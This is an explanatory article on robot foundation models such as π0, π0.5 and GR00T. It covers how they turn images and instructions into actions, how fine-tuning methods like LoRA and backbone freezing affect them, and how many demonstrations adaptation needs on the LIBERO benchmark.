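# Fine-tuning foundation models for robots, and the difficulty of interpreting them

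## Robot foundation models and why they are adapted

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its developers train it on a broad mixture of images, text, video and recordings of robots at work. The laboratory or company that wants to use it then usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples from its own robot, workplace and tasks. Most of these models share a design that dates from 2023, and by November 2026 manufacturers were trying them out on factory work. The rules the network uses to choose movements come from training rather than from a programmer, and they are spread over billions of numbers. Fine-tuning changes these rules again, so an engineer who wants to know why the robot reached for one tin and not the one beside it has no obvious place to look.

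In robotics, a policy is a function that maps what a robot senses, and the instruction it is given, to its next actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built by training a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, to output robot actions. A world-action model (WAM) usually starts from a video-generating network instead, and predicts future images along with the actions. A robot's embodiment is its physical form, including its joints, gripper and cameras.

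### From an instruction to a movement

A robot arm at a table with a tin of soup, some other groceries and a basket might be given the instruction "put the soup in the basket". π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, is a convenient model to follow through this task because the paper *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and gives timings for most of them.

The model takes in two or three camera images, the words of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. An image encoder converts each image into a series of vectors, and each word or piece of a word in the instruction becomes a vector of the same length. These vectors, called tokens, pass into the backbone, the pre-trained part of the policy that processes images and text. In π0 the backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets).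 PaliGemma had already learned from web images and captions to connect the word "soup" with pictures of soup before it was trained on any robot data. In each of its layers, the tokens exchange information through attention, which mixes each token's vector with a weighted combination of the others. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations.

A smaller set of 300 million weights, the action expert, generates the movement. It starts from a block of random numbers with room for fifty future actions and refines the block in ten steps. At each step it draws on the backbone's activations, computes a direction in which to shift the whole block, and the program adds a tenth of that direction:

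A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here A is the block of actions, o is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles) and v is the network's output. After ten steps the noise has become an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The action tokens can attend to the image and text tokens, but the image and text tokens can't attend to the action tokens, so the backbone needs to run only once per chunk.

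On the Franka arm, one of the robots that Black and colleagues used, each action consists of eight numbers, one for each of the seven joints and one for the gripper. The arm carries out twenty actions a second, so a chunk of fifty covers 2.5 seconds. It executes only the first sixteen, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the model computes a new chunk from new images. The UR5e arm has the same timing, while the other robots carry out fifty actions a second and get a new chunk every half second. Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the backbone and 27 for the ten refinement steps. Between computations, the robot follows its chunk without using new images, so if an object rolls away just after the cameras capture it, the Franka arm keeps heading for the old spot for most of a second.

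To turn the numbers in the chunk into motion, π0's successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), passes them as target positions to PD controllers, short feedback formulas that push each joint towards its target. π0.5 also adds a stage before the chunk, in which the model writes a brief subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert then works from this subtask instead of the original instruction. In the soup example, the subtask might be "pick up the soup", and after the grasp it would change to something about the basket.

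### Two stages of training

The training examples for the movements are demonstrations, each a recording of a task being done, usually by a person steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). The recording stores the camera images and joint readings at each moment, along with what the operator made the robot do next. In behaviour cloning, the standard method, developers train the policy to reproduce the operator's actions from those images and readings. They then test the policy by letting it run without an operator. One complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a real robot, is called a rollout.

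Developers train in two stages because no single set of demonstrations does everything they need. For the pre-training of π0, Black and colleagues assembled about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, and added an open collection of data from 22 robots. Much of this material is uneven in quality, which is useful because the policy learns from operators recovering from their mistakes. A policy trained only on flawless demonstrations would have almost no examples of how to do this. The second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, uses a smaller and cleaner set of demonstrations for the target task. In the π0 work, this set ranged from five hours of recordings for the simplest tasks to a hundred or more for the hardest.

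A robot foundation model can be adapted for a single workbench or for a whole class of places, such as homes. In the first training phase of π0.5, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than the wheeled household robots it would eventually control, such as other robots, web images, and questions and answers about pictures. Only about 400 hours of data showed such robots working in homes. The second phase specialised the model for household work in general, and Black and colleagues tested it in three homes that were not in the training data.

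### Why a general model seldom works unchanged

Pre-trained VLAs can perform well on tasks without further training, but they are "rarely deployed directly" (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026, *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*). Without adaptation, π0 folded shirts and cleared easy tables almost without error, but its pre-training data already included those tasks on those robots. Pre-trained VLAs are less suited to tasks and robots outside their training data, partly for mundane reasons.

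Commanding a π0 robot takes between seven and seventeen numbers, depending on the robot, and π0 pads every action with zeros to eighteen so that one network can serve them all. Some of these robots have three cameras, while those in the open datasets often have one or two. The open datasets also record between two and ten actions a second, compared with twenty or fifty for Physical Intelligence's own robots. π0.5 rescales each number in an action to run from −1 to 1 according to its range in the individual dataset, so the same output can mean a small turn of the wrist on one robot and a large one on another.

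Two laboratories with the same arm may still need different policies because their action formats can differ. The Franka arm in the π0 work takes eight numbers per action. A widely used simulation of a Franka arm takes seven, which specify how the hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. *Beyond VLAs*, an NVIDIA post that argues for WAMs, states that they too require a separate post-training run for each new embodiment.

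The objects and the precision required also vary with the domain, meaning the kind of work and the setting in which the robot does it. On an assembly line, the parts are known in advance and the tolerances are tight. NVIDIA says that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is using NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model in server production and that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). The same researchers acknowledge that the model takes in no direct touch data and sometimes misses subtle errors such as a half-turned screw, which might matter in a server but hardly matter in a kitchen.

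In surgery, the difficulty is collecting training data, because a hospital cannot let a half-trained policy practise on patients. NVIDIA (2026) reports that LEM Surgical trains the autonomous arms of its Dynamis robot partly on synthetic data generated by a model called Cosmos Transfer. This is a company announcement, so it shows what developers are attempting but is little evidence of how well the arms perform.

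A driving model produces a different kind of output from a model that controls a gripper. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter model for robotaxis that takes images from all around the vehicle and produces a path for it to follow, along with labels such as "stop" or "yield". A separate planning program receives both. Demonstrations of putting soup into baskets would be of little use for steering, since the vehicle has no gripper and nothing to pick up.

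### From RT-2 to the world-action models of 2026

Google DeepMind introduced the vision-language-action model (VLA) in July 2023 with RT-2. Its developers fine-tuned vision-language models, which could already describe pictures, on robot demonstrations. They rounded each component of the hand's movement to one of 256 levels and gave each level a token, so the model produced movements the same way it produced sentences. A group led at Stanford released OpenVLA in June 2024, with 7 billion parameters, open weights and training data from 22 embodiments. It also produced actions as tokens, one action at a time. Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on their own data for comparison and found that it struggled, which they attributed to its lack of action chunks.

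π0 appeared in October 2024 with the separate action expert, and π0.5 in April 2025 with a broader training mixture. By the end of that year the action expert had grown to 860 million parameters in π0.6, the model that *π∗0.6* (2025) builds on. NVIDIA's GR00T family, which began with N1 in March 2025 and was designed for humanoid robots, has a similar division of labour. A vision-language model processes the scene and the instruction, and an action head (another name for the action expert) turns noise into movements by a process much like π0's. Chand and Villa Floran count 1.07 billion trainable parameters outside the vision-language model in N1.5 and 1.62 billion in N1.7.

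These are all VLAs, and they share a weakness that comes from the backbone. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) gives two examples. A VLA can follow an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because web data connects her name with her face and robot data supplies the motion. But it fails at "untie the shoelace" if no demonstration contained that motion. Captioned still images show what things are but contain very little information about how they move when pulled.

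Video carries more of it. DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, starts from a network that generates video. Given the camera frames so far, the instruction and the state of the joints, it predicts the next stretch of video and the next actions together. The joint prediction can be split into two factors:

p(video, actions | past frames, instruction, joints) = p(video | past frames, instruction, joints) × p(actions | past frames, video, joints)

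The first factor is a forecast of what the cameras will record. The second is an inverse-dynamics model, which works out what movements would produce the forecast. DreamZero computes both in one network. After the robot executes a chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones so that forecast errors do not accumulate. Generating video is slow, and DreamZero needed a 38-fold speed-up to reach about seven chunks a second. In the developer's own tests, Ye and colleagues report more than twice the average task progress of the best VLAs on new tasks and in new environments.

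*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes four ways to use the prediction of future images, including DreamZero's joint prediction. A policy can also generate the images first and have a separate module infer the actions, or pass the video network's intermediate features to the action module without producing finished images. Alternatively, developers can use image prediction only as an extra task during training, and this may be enough. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises an experiment in which the developers of a model named FastWAM found that most of the gain came from training on video, not from generating it while the robot runs.

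In November 2026 NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, which moves the GR00T line from VLAs to WAMs. According to Infobae, its training data consists of 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn on the head by people at work, which is more than nine-tenths of the total, 10,184 hours recorded with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots. Arms with parallel-jaw grippers, robotic hands and humanoids share one architecture, and small modules specific to each machine convert the model's output into motor commands, according to a Russian report, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). NVIDIA has promised to release the weights in December 2026. Even this model averaged only 40 per cent success on fifty tasks it had not been trained on, before it received any demonstrations of them.

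### LIBERO

Comparing these models on real robots takes a lot of staff time, so many researchers use a simulation named LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) originally introduced it to study whether a robot that learns one task after another forgets the earlier ones. The simulation contains 130 tasks, each with fifty demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. The robot is a Franka Panda arm with one external camera and one at the wrist, and it uses the seven-number action described in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026).

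Most papers on VLAs use four suites of ten tasks, each of which varies something different:

| Suite | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the target bowl stands; a second, identical bowl is always present |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object the robot must pick up and place |
| LIBERO-Goal | What the robot must do, with the same objects in the same layout |
| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks that chain several steps |

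A task succeeds when a set of logical conditions becomes true. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it. The simulator checks only these conditions, so a policy that knocks over the plate on its way to the drawer still succeeds.

Researchers now typically fine-tune a pre-trained model on a suite's demonstrations and then test it with rollouts of the same ten tasks. Each suite originally had 500 demonstrations, but many groups use the modified version that came with OpenVLA, as *Alignment-Guided Flow Transformer for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Learning* (2026) does, which probably explains why Chand and Villa Floran count between 379 and 454. After training on all of them, five of the six models in their study succeeded in 97 to 99 per cent of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. Scores that high make it hard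 to tell good models apart. The policy has also practised these tasks in scenes much like the test scenes, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in a new kitchen or with a new arm. LIBERO is still valuable for studying a policy's internals, because a researcher can restore exactly the same scene, change one word of the instruction and run the policy again.

### What an engineer can read in a classical robot

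In a classical industrial arm, an engineer can trace a movement back to the part of the program that produced it. For a flat arm with two joints, the position of the hand follows from the lengths of the two links, l₁ and l₂, and the two joint angles, θ₁ and θ₂:

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

This is the arm's kinematic model. Solving it backwards gives the joint angles that put the hand at a chosen point. A planner lists the points along the way and checks them against a map of obstacles, and a PD controller then drives each joint with

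torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × angular velocity

where P and D are constants that the engineer has tuned. Each symbol in these formulas had a meaning before the robot ever moved. The model can still be wrong, since links bend and gears wear, but the engineer can measure the arm, compare it with the formula and find the term that is off.

π0.5 keeps only the PD controllers from the older control structure. Black and colleagues run it without a trajectory planner or collision detection, so the network decides internally where the arm goes, whereas a planner would have output the path as a list of points. Some domains keep more of the older structure. Alpamayo, for example, has a separate planning program, but a network still proposes the path.

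Anyone who has the model's weights can record every activation during a rollout. In π0's backbone, that means a vector of 2,048 numbers for every token at each of 18 layers, or close to 37,000 numbers per token each time the model computes a chunk of actions. These numbers are hard to interpret because no designer assigned any of them to the soup, the basket or the distance between the two, and behaviour cloning rewards the right movement regardless of what the numbers represent. To find out whether some combination of numbers represents the basket, researchers have to experiment. For instance, they can fit a probe that estimates the basket's position from the activations, or copy activations from one run into another and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.

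## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Fine-tuning changes a robot policy's weights but leaves its layout, meaning its layers and the order in which they compute, almost unchanged. The final weights depend on the recorded examples, the loss (the formula that scores each prediction), and which parts of the network the developers allow to change. Published experiments on which parts to change partly contradict one another.

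### From recordings to a checkpoint

*On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie, 2026) adapts π0 to a UR5e arm for four assembly tasks. The arm had to put a bolt into a round hole, put one into a hexagonal recess, pick the right bolt from a tray and drop it in a bin, and press a bearing into its housing. For each task, operators recorded 200 demonstrations by moving a 3D-printed replica of the arm, which the real arm copied joint by joint. The 800 recordings last about 5.5 hours, an average of 25 seconds each. Sixty times a second, the software stored three camera images, the six joint angles, the state of the gripper and the seven target values the operator commanded. The policy learns to reproduce these targets, which can differ from the position the arm reaches, for example when it pushes the bearing against friction.

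The software then normalises each number in the joint readings and actions by subtracting its average over all 800 recordings and dividing by its standard deviation. If a joint's target averages 1.2 radians with a standard deviation of 0.4, a target of 1.44 becomes 0.6. The finished model has to ship with the same statistics, because the software needs them to convert the model's outputs back into joint angles. With statistics from another dataset, say an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 0.6 would send the joint to 1.3 radians instead of 1.44.

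At each training step, the program picks 24 or 32 random moments from the recordings. For each one, it gives the network the images, the instruction and the joint readings, and uses the next thirty recorded actions, half a second of movement at the recording rate, as the chunk to predict. It computes the loss and, for every trainable weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The AdamW optimiser then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Ferchau and colleagues ran 60,000 such steps. At 24 moments per step, the run drew 1.44 million moments from recordings that contain about 1.2 million, so it used each one little more than once on average. Neighbouring moments are nearly identical, however, so the network still trained on every situation many times.

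During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A low loss means that the predictions resemble the operator's actions, but the robot may still fail the task, so developers also compare checkpoints by running rollouts. This takes little time in simulation. Chand and Villa Floran ran 400 rollouts for each checkpoint and reported the best one. At a success rate of 75 per cent, 400 rollouts give a standard error of about two percentage points, and picking the highest of several results tends to overstate the success rate slightly. On a real arm, 400 rollouts per checkpoint would take days. Ferchau and colleagues tested every configuration after 60,000 steps, with twenty attempts at each task.

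### Flow matching and its alternatives

In training, π0's action expert has to learn the direction of the ten steps that turn random numbers into an action chunk. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the loss that both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use, known as flow matching. The training program takes a recorded action chunk x₁, draws a block of random numbers x₀ of the same size, picks a random t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

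x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network receives this noisy action together with t and the backbone's output o, and predicts a velocity v. The target velocity is x₁ − x₀, the straight line from the noise to the recorded action, and the loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For a single joint with a normalised target of 0.6, the program might draw a noise value of −1.0 and t = 0.25. The noisy action is then 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6, and the target velocity is 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. If the network predicts 1.2, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. When the robot runs, a network that predicted 1.6 at every step would move the action from −1.0 to 0.6 in ten steps of 0.16.

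The network never receives x₁ as input, so it has to estimate the destination from the images and the noisy value. This is useful when the demonstrations contain more than one good answer. Suppose operators passed an obstacle on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) half the time. Halfway through the refinement, a noisy value of 0.5 probably belongs to a recording that passed on the right. The average destination for that value is about 0.76, and for −0.5 it is about −0.76. The refinement therefore drifts to one side or the other, depending on the noise it started from.

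In direct regression, the network outputs the action in one step, without starting from noise. A prediction of 0.4 for a target of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. In the obstacle example, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, which steers the arm into the obstacle. Even so, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, chose a form of regression to compare 24 vision-language models as backbones. They had found that with flow matching, results varied so much that they needed many more rollouts, and success rates swung between checkpoints late in training. Their simpler policies were still competitive with flow-matching ones in simulation.

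Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA predict tokens instead, each standing for a level in the range of an action value. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, each level is 0.0078 wide, and 0.6 falls into level 204, counting from zero. The network assigns a probability to every level, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct level. If p is one half, the loss is 0.69. Such a model can represent the choice at the obstacle by putting half the probability on each side. But the loss ignores distance, so probability placed on a neighbouring level raises it as much as probability placed at the far end of the range. These models also produce their tokens one after another, which limits how often they can command the robot.

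### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and π0 has 3.24 billion. The AdamW optimiser also stores two running averages for each weight it trains. Ferchau and colleagues put the memory for weights and optimiser at 36.2 GiB, which is consistent with four bytes for each weight and eight for its two averages. Training also needs memory for activations, so they used an 80 GB data-centre card.

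LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, cuts this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) B A x

where A and B are the new matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. The backbone's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so a matrix that turns one such vector into another has 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights. At rank 32, A has 32 rows and 2,048 columns, and B has 2,048 rows and 32 columns. Each holds 65,536 weights, which makes 131,072 together, or one thirty-second of the original matrix. The price is a restriction on what the adapter can express. A reduces the input to 32 numbers, and B can only use these to scale 32 fixed directions in the output, whereas full fine-tuning can alter the layer in any of 2,048 directions. After training, developers can add the product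 of B and A to W₀, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

A more drastic way to reduce training is to freeze the backbone and train only the action expert. In selective tuning, developers first measure which components matter for the task, then train only those. They can combine these methods, and what they describe as "LoRA fine-tuning" is often a combination.

### Four assembly tasks on a UR5e

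In the assembly study, for example, Ferchau and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of sub-goals it completed, so an arm that grasps the bearing but fails to seat it still gets some credit. The figures below are averages of this task progress over eighty attempts, not success rates.

| What they trained | Trained weights (millions) | Memory without activations (GiB) | Average task progress |
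|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,238 | 36.2 | 0.76 |
| Rank-32 adapters in backbone and action expert; vision encoder in full | 496 | 10.8 | 0.74 |
| Rank-32 adapters everywhere, including the vision encoder | 91 | 7.0 | 0.43 |
| Rank-32 adapters; vision encoder frozen | 81 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Action expert in full; backbone frozen | 315 | 9.0 | 0.15 |

π0 scored zero without fine-tuning, although its pre-training data included UR5e arms. LoRA came within two points of full fine-tuning, used less than a third of the memory, and ran on a consumer GPU with 24 GB.

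The second row's count of 496 million trained weights is high for LoRA, which is supposed to train very few. The rank-32 adapters account for only 81 million of them. The other 415 million, more than four-fifths of the total, are in the vision encoder, which Ferchau and colleagues trained in full in their standard LoRA set-up. When they froze the encoder, progress fell sharply to 0.14, and adapters inside the encoder recovered only part of the loss. LoRA still offers a practical saving, but the study supports using it for the language layers and the action expert, and suggests that it's a poor fit for the encoder.

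The result also does not prove that LoRA equals full fine-tuning. The 95 per cent intervals extend about seven or eight points on either side, so a real difference of several points could have gone undetected. Progress ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 across ranks from 8 to 256 and two uneven splits between backbone and action expert, and none of these runs differed significantly from full fine-tuning. Ferchau and colleagues found no gain above rank 32 but caution that their choice of α may slow learning at high ranks.

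They also subtracted the weights before full fine-tuning from those after it, and analysed the change using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by size. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights, the 32 largest directions covered only about 37 per cent of the change in the language part of the backbone and 57 per cent in the action expert (measured by squared size). Covering 95 per cent took around 1,400 directions in the language part and 440 in the action expert. Yet the arm did about as well with adapters limited to 32 directions, so much of what full fine-tuning does to the weights seems unnecessary for the task. This makes it harder to learn what a policy has picked up by comparing its weights before and after, since the comparison doesn't show which changes matter.

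Rank 32 was far too low in another experiment with π0. In *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model for an AgileX PiPER arm, which was absent from the pre-training data, using 120 demonstrations for each of four tasks. When they trained on each task separately, rank 32 gave success rates of 40 to 47 per cent. Rank 128 gave 80 to 100 per cent, about the same as full fine-tuning.

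One likely reason is that the arm was new to π0. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on recordings of a Franka arm, which was already in its training data, the weight changes needed fewer directions. Another reason is probably the vision encoder, which they do not seem to have trained in full. At rank 32 they trained 2.4 per cent of the weights. Ferchau and colleagues trained a similar share when they froze the encoder or gave it only adapters, but 15 per cent in their successful run. Kim and colleagues also found that the encoder needed the highest ranks of any part of the model, which agrees with the assembly study.

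A single adapter also has trouble when it must serve several tasks. When trained on all four tasks at once, a rank-128 adapter averaged 60 per cent success, compared with 83 per cent for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues propose a variant, LoRA-SP, in which a small additional network scores 128 candidate directions for each input and layer. The layer then uses only as many of the highest-scoring directions as it needs to reach 90 per cent of the total squared score. LoRA-SP used 76 directions on average and matched the 83 per cent of full fine-tuning. However, its reported success rate on one of the tasks, opening a pot, is 80 per cent in one of the paper's two results tables and 60 per cent in the other.

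### Freezing the backbone

In the assembly study, freezing π0's whole backbone was about as harmful as freezing the vision encoder alone. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned six VLAs on LIBERO with all the available demonstrations, once in full and once with the vision encoder and language model frozen, and found that the harm from freezing the backbone depends on the model.

On LIBERO-Spatial, π0 and π0.5 each lost 23 points and ended at about 75 per cent. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long, π0 fell from 85 to 30 per cent and π0.5 from 98 to 47. GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 lost at most 6 points on either suite, and N1.6 and N1.7 each gained about 1 on LIBERO-Long. The frozen π0 run on LIBERO-Long made six passes through the data instead of the full run's eight. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the fully tuned model had passed 70 per cent well before its sixth pass.

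Chand and Villa Floran suggest that the difference comes from pre-training. NVIDIA kept the vision-language model largely frozen while it pre-trained GR00T, so the action head learned to work with fixed inputs. Physical Intelligence trained the backbone and action expert of its π models together, so each adjusted to changes in the other, and further adaptation may depend on updating both.

They call this evidence correlational. A proper test would pre-train the same model twice, once with the vision-language model frozen and once without, and change nothing else, which would be prohibitively expensive. They instead compared released models, which also differ in training data, architecture and size. For example, freezing leaves the π models with 0.58 to 0.69 billion trainable weights, far fewer than the GR00T action heads have, and a larger head might cope better regardless of how the model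 was pre-trained. The original GR00T N1 doesn't fit the explanation neatly either, since it lost 8 and 12 points despite the similar approach to pre-training. Whatever the cause, a team that can only afford to train the action head would do better with a recent GR00T than with π0.5, at least on these simulated tasks.

Several other comparisons also favour training the backbone. In *When to Switch* (2026), average success on the simulated benchmark VLABench rose from 33.0 to 38.9 per cent when the researchers trained the vision-language backbone along with the action expert. The largest gains came on the tests of instructions and of unfamiliar textures, which depend most on the backbone. The researchers still kept the backbone frozen in their main experiments to save memory. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) reports that when only the action expert was trained, the model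 fitted poorly even in situations like those in the training data.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) offers a possible account of how fine-tuning changes the vision encoder. It compares two VLAs trained with the same recipe, except that one had a frozen encoder, and measures how closely each model's internal representation of images and text aligns with the robot's movements. Freezing the encoder lowered this alignment by 41 per cent and success on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, by 40 per cent. On this account, fine-tuning reorganises the information the model extracts from an image around the arm's next movement. With only two models in the comparison, the two drops could also have a common cause, rather than lower alignment reducing success.

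Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, found nearly the opposite on the same benchmark. Their model had two vision encoders, and freezing both raised average success from 13.5 to 20 per cent. Freezing only DINOv2, the encoder that supplies depth and geometry, raised it to 30.5 per cent. Freezing the language layers instead reduced success to zero. They argue that training on a small robot dataset damages what the encoders learned from millions of images. However, the whole gain from freezing both encoders came from one of four tasks, picking up an aubergine, which went from 2 to 34 per cent while the others stayed level or got worse. Freezing DINOv2 alone improved all four tasks, so that result is more convincing. The evidence is strong that the language layers must adapt when a plain vision-language model becomes a robot policy. Whether its vision encoder should adapt too seems to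 vary with the encoder and the tasks.

### Tuning chosen attention heads

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents Robotic Steering, a method that uses the model's activations to decide what to train. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weighting of the tokens. The backbone of π0 and π0.5 has 18 layers of 8 heads, for a total of 144 heads.

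Mitra and colleagues run the unmodified model on 20 demonstrations of the new task and record the output of every head. For each head and each recorded moment, they find the 10 to 40 moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, and average the operator's actions at those moments. If this average is close to the action at the original moment, the head groups together situations that call for similar movements. They select the twenty heads whose averages are closest to the operator's actual actions. The calculation takes about twelve seconds once they have the activations. Then they train rank-8 adapters on these heads, along with feed-forward layers in the backbone and a few small connecting parts. The vision encoder and most of the action expert stay frozen.

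The baseline is the standard LoRA recipe for the π models, which adds adapters to all heads and trains the entire vision encoder. Both methods used the same 20 demonstrations on a Franka arm. The table gives success rates as percentages of 40 attempts.

| Task | π0, LoRA | π0, Robotic Steering | π0.5, LoRA | π0.5, Robotic Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a mug | 75 | 80 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
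| Press a button hard | 45 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Pick up a cube | 75 | 90 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 60 | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 27.5 |

Robotic Steering did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the margins are small (80 against 75 per cent is a difference of two attempts). Training took 14 to 21 per cent less time. Mitra and colleagues claim a 96 per cent reduction in trainable parameters. Their parameter figures are probably in megabytes, because they list 12,799.5 million for full fine-tuning of a model with fewer than 4 billion weights, but the unit doesn't affect the ratio.

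It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from picking the right heads. On the marker task, adapting only the selected heads' queries, which control what information each head draws on, gave 10 per cent success. Adapting the feed-forward layers as well raised this to 80 per cent. Most of the learning therefore seems to depend on the feed-forward layers, and the selection of heads only partly determines which of those are trained. But training all 144 heads with the same parts frozen reached only 45 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the best twenty. Another selection method, which adds noise to each head and picks those whose disruption hurts the predictions most, led to 15 per cent. So the choice of heads makes some difference, and the heads that the model already depends on may be the wrong ones to train. Mitra and colleagues did not fine-tune twenty heads picked at random,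 the obvious way to measure how much their selection adds.

These results also seem to clash with the assembly study, where freezing the vision encoder ruined the policy, but the two studies had different starting points. Mitra and colleagues began with versions of π0 and π0.5 already adapted to DROID, a large collection of Franka recordings, and copied DROID's robot and camera set-up exactly. Their encoder therefore had less to relearn than one adapting to a new workbench and new cameras.

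## How many demonstrations adaptation needs

A policy should need fewer demonstrations when it has less to relearn. A model's sample efficiency is how few demonstrations it needs to reach a given success rate after fine-tuning. Developers usually publish two other figures: zero-shot success, which is how often the model completes a task before receiving any demonstrations of it, and full-data success, which is how often it does so after training on every available demonstration.

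A model's success rate after fine-tuning on a full benchmark dataset does not show how well it will do with the few demonstrations a workshop could record in an afternoon. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0 and π0.5 both succeed in 97 to 98 per cent of rollouts after fine-tuning on all 432 demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeds in 36 per cent and π0.5 in 75 per cent.

### Six models on LIBERO

These results come from Chand and Villa Floran, who fine-tuned six VLAs on the four LIBERO suites in 120 runs and tested the checkpoints in more than 550,000 simulated rollouts. They trained the models on nested subsets of each suite's demonstrations. The table gives each run's best success rate in per cent, with the number of demonstrations in the column heads.

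| Model | Spatial, 25 | Spatial, 50 | Spatial, all 432 | Long, 50 | Long, 100 | Long, all 379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 35.8 | 63.0 | 97.7 | 14.5 | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8 | 73.0 | 98.8 | 24.5 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5 | 30.8 | 97.2 | 28.0 | 56.0 | 88.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5 | 60.5 | 97.2 | 30.0 | 52.0 | 89.8 |

The sixth model, the original GR00T N1, was fine-tuned only on the full data and scored 84 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial. The other five score within two points of one another on that benchmark when fine-tuned on all the data, but with 50 demonstrations their scores range from 31 to 94 per cent.

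To turn such gaps into a saving, Chand and Villa Floran take one model's success with B demonstrations and look for B′, the smallest tested number with which another model does at least as well:

saving = B / B′

For example, π0 reaches 63.0 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial with 50 demonstrations. π0.5 reaches 52.5 per cent with 15 and 75.0 per cent with 25, so B′ is 25 and π0 needs twice as many demonstrations. π0.5 would probably match π0's 63.0 per cent with around 20, which would make the true ratio about 2.5. Across suites and budgets, π0 needs two to five times as many demonstrations as π0.5. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 did better with 25 than π0 did with 100. Since the two models share an architecture, the advantage probably comes from π0.5's broader pre-training.

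The measure is coarse because it depends on which numbers of demonstrations were tested. On LIBERO-Goal, GR00T N1.5 reached 51.2 per cent with 50 demonstrations and π0.5 reached 50.0 per cent with 25. The measure therefore counts no saving for π0.5, although the 1.2-point difference is well within the noise of 400 rollouts.

A newer model can be harder to adapt. NVIDIA reported better zero-shot performance with each GR00T release, yet N1.5 beat N1.6 and N1.7 on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal at every number of demonstrations tested. With 25 demonstrations, N1.5 reached 36 to 47 per cent on these suites, while the newer models reached 5 to 28 per cent. The newer models were slightly ahead only on LIBERO-Long. A team with few recordings and short tasks might therefore do better with N1.5, despite its weaker reported zero-shot performance.

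Each budget covers all ten tasks of a suite together, so fifty demonstrations means an average of five per task, and a budget of five leaves at least half of the tasks with none. With five demonstrations, π0.5 still succeeded in 30 per cent of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. The tasks in that suite differ mainly in where the bowl stands, so a demonstration of one also teaches the policy something about the other nine. A factory automating a single task gets no help from related tasks, so it can't estimate how many demonstrations it needs by dividing these budgets by ten.

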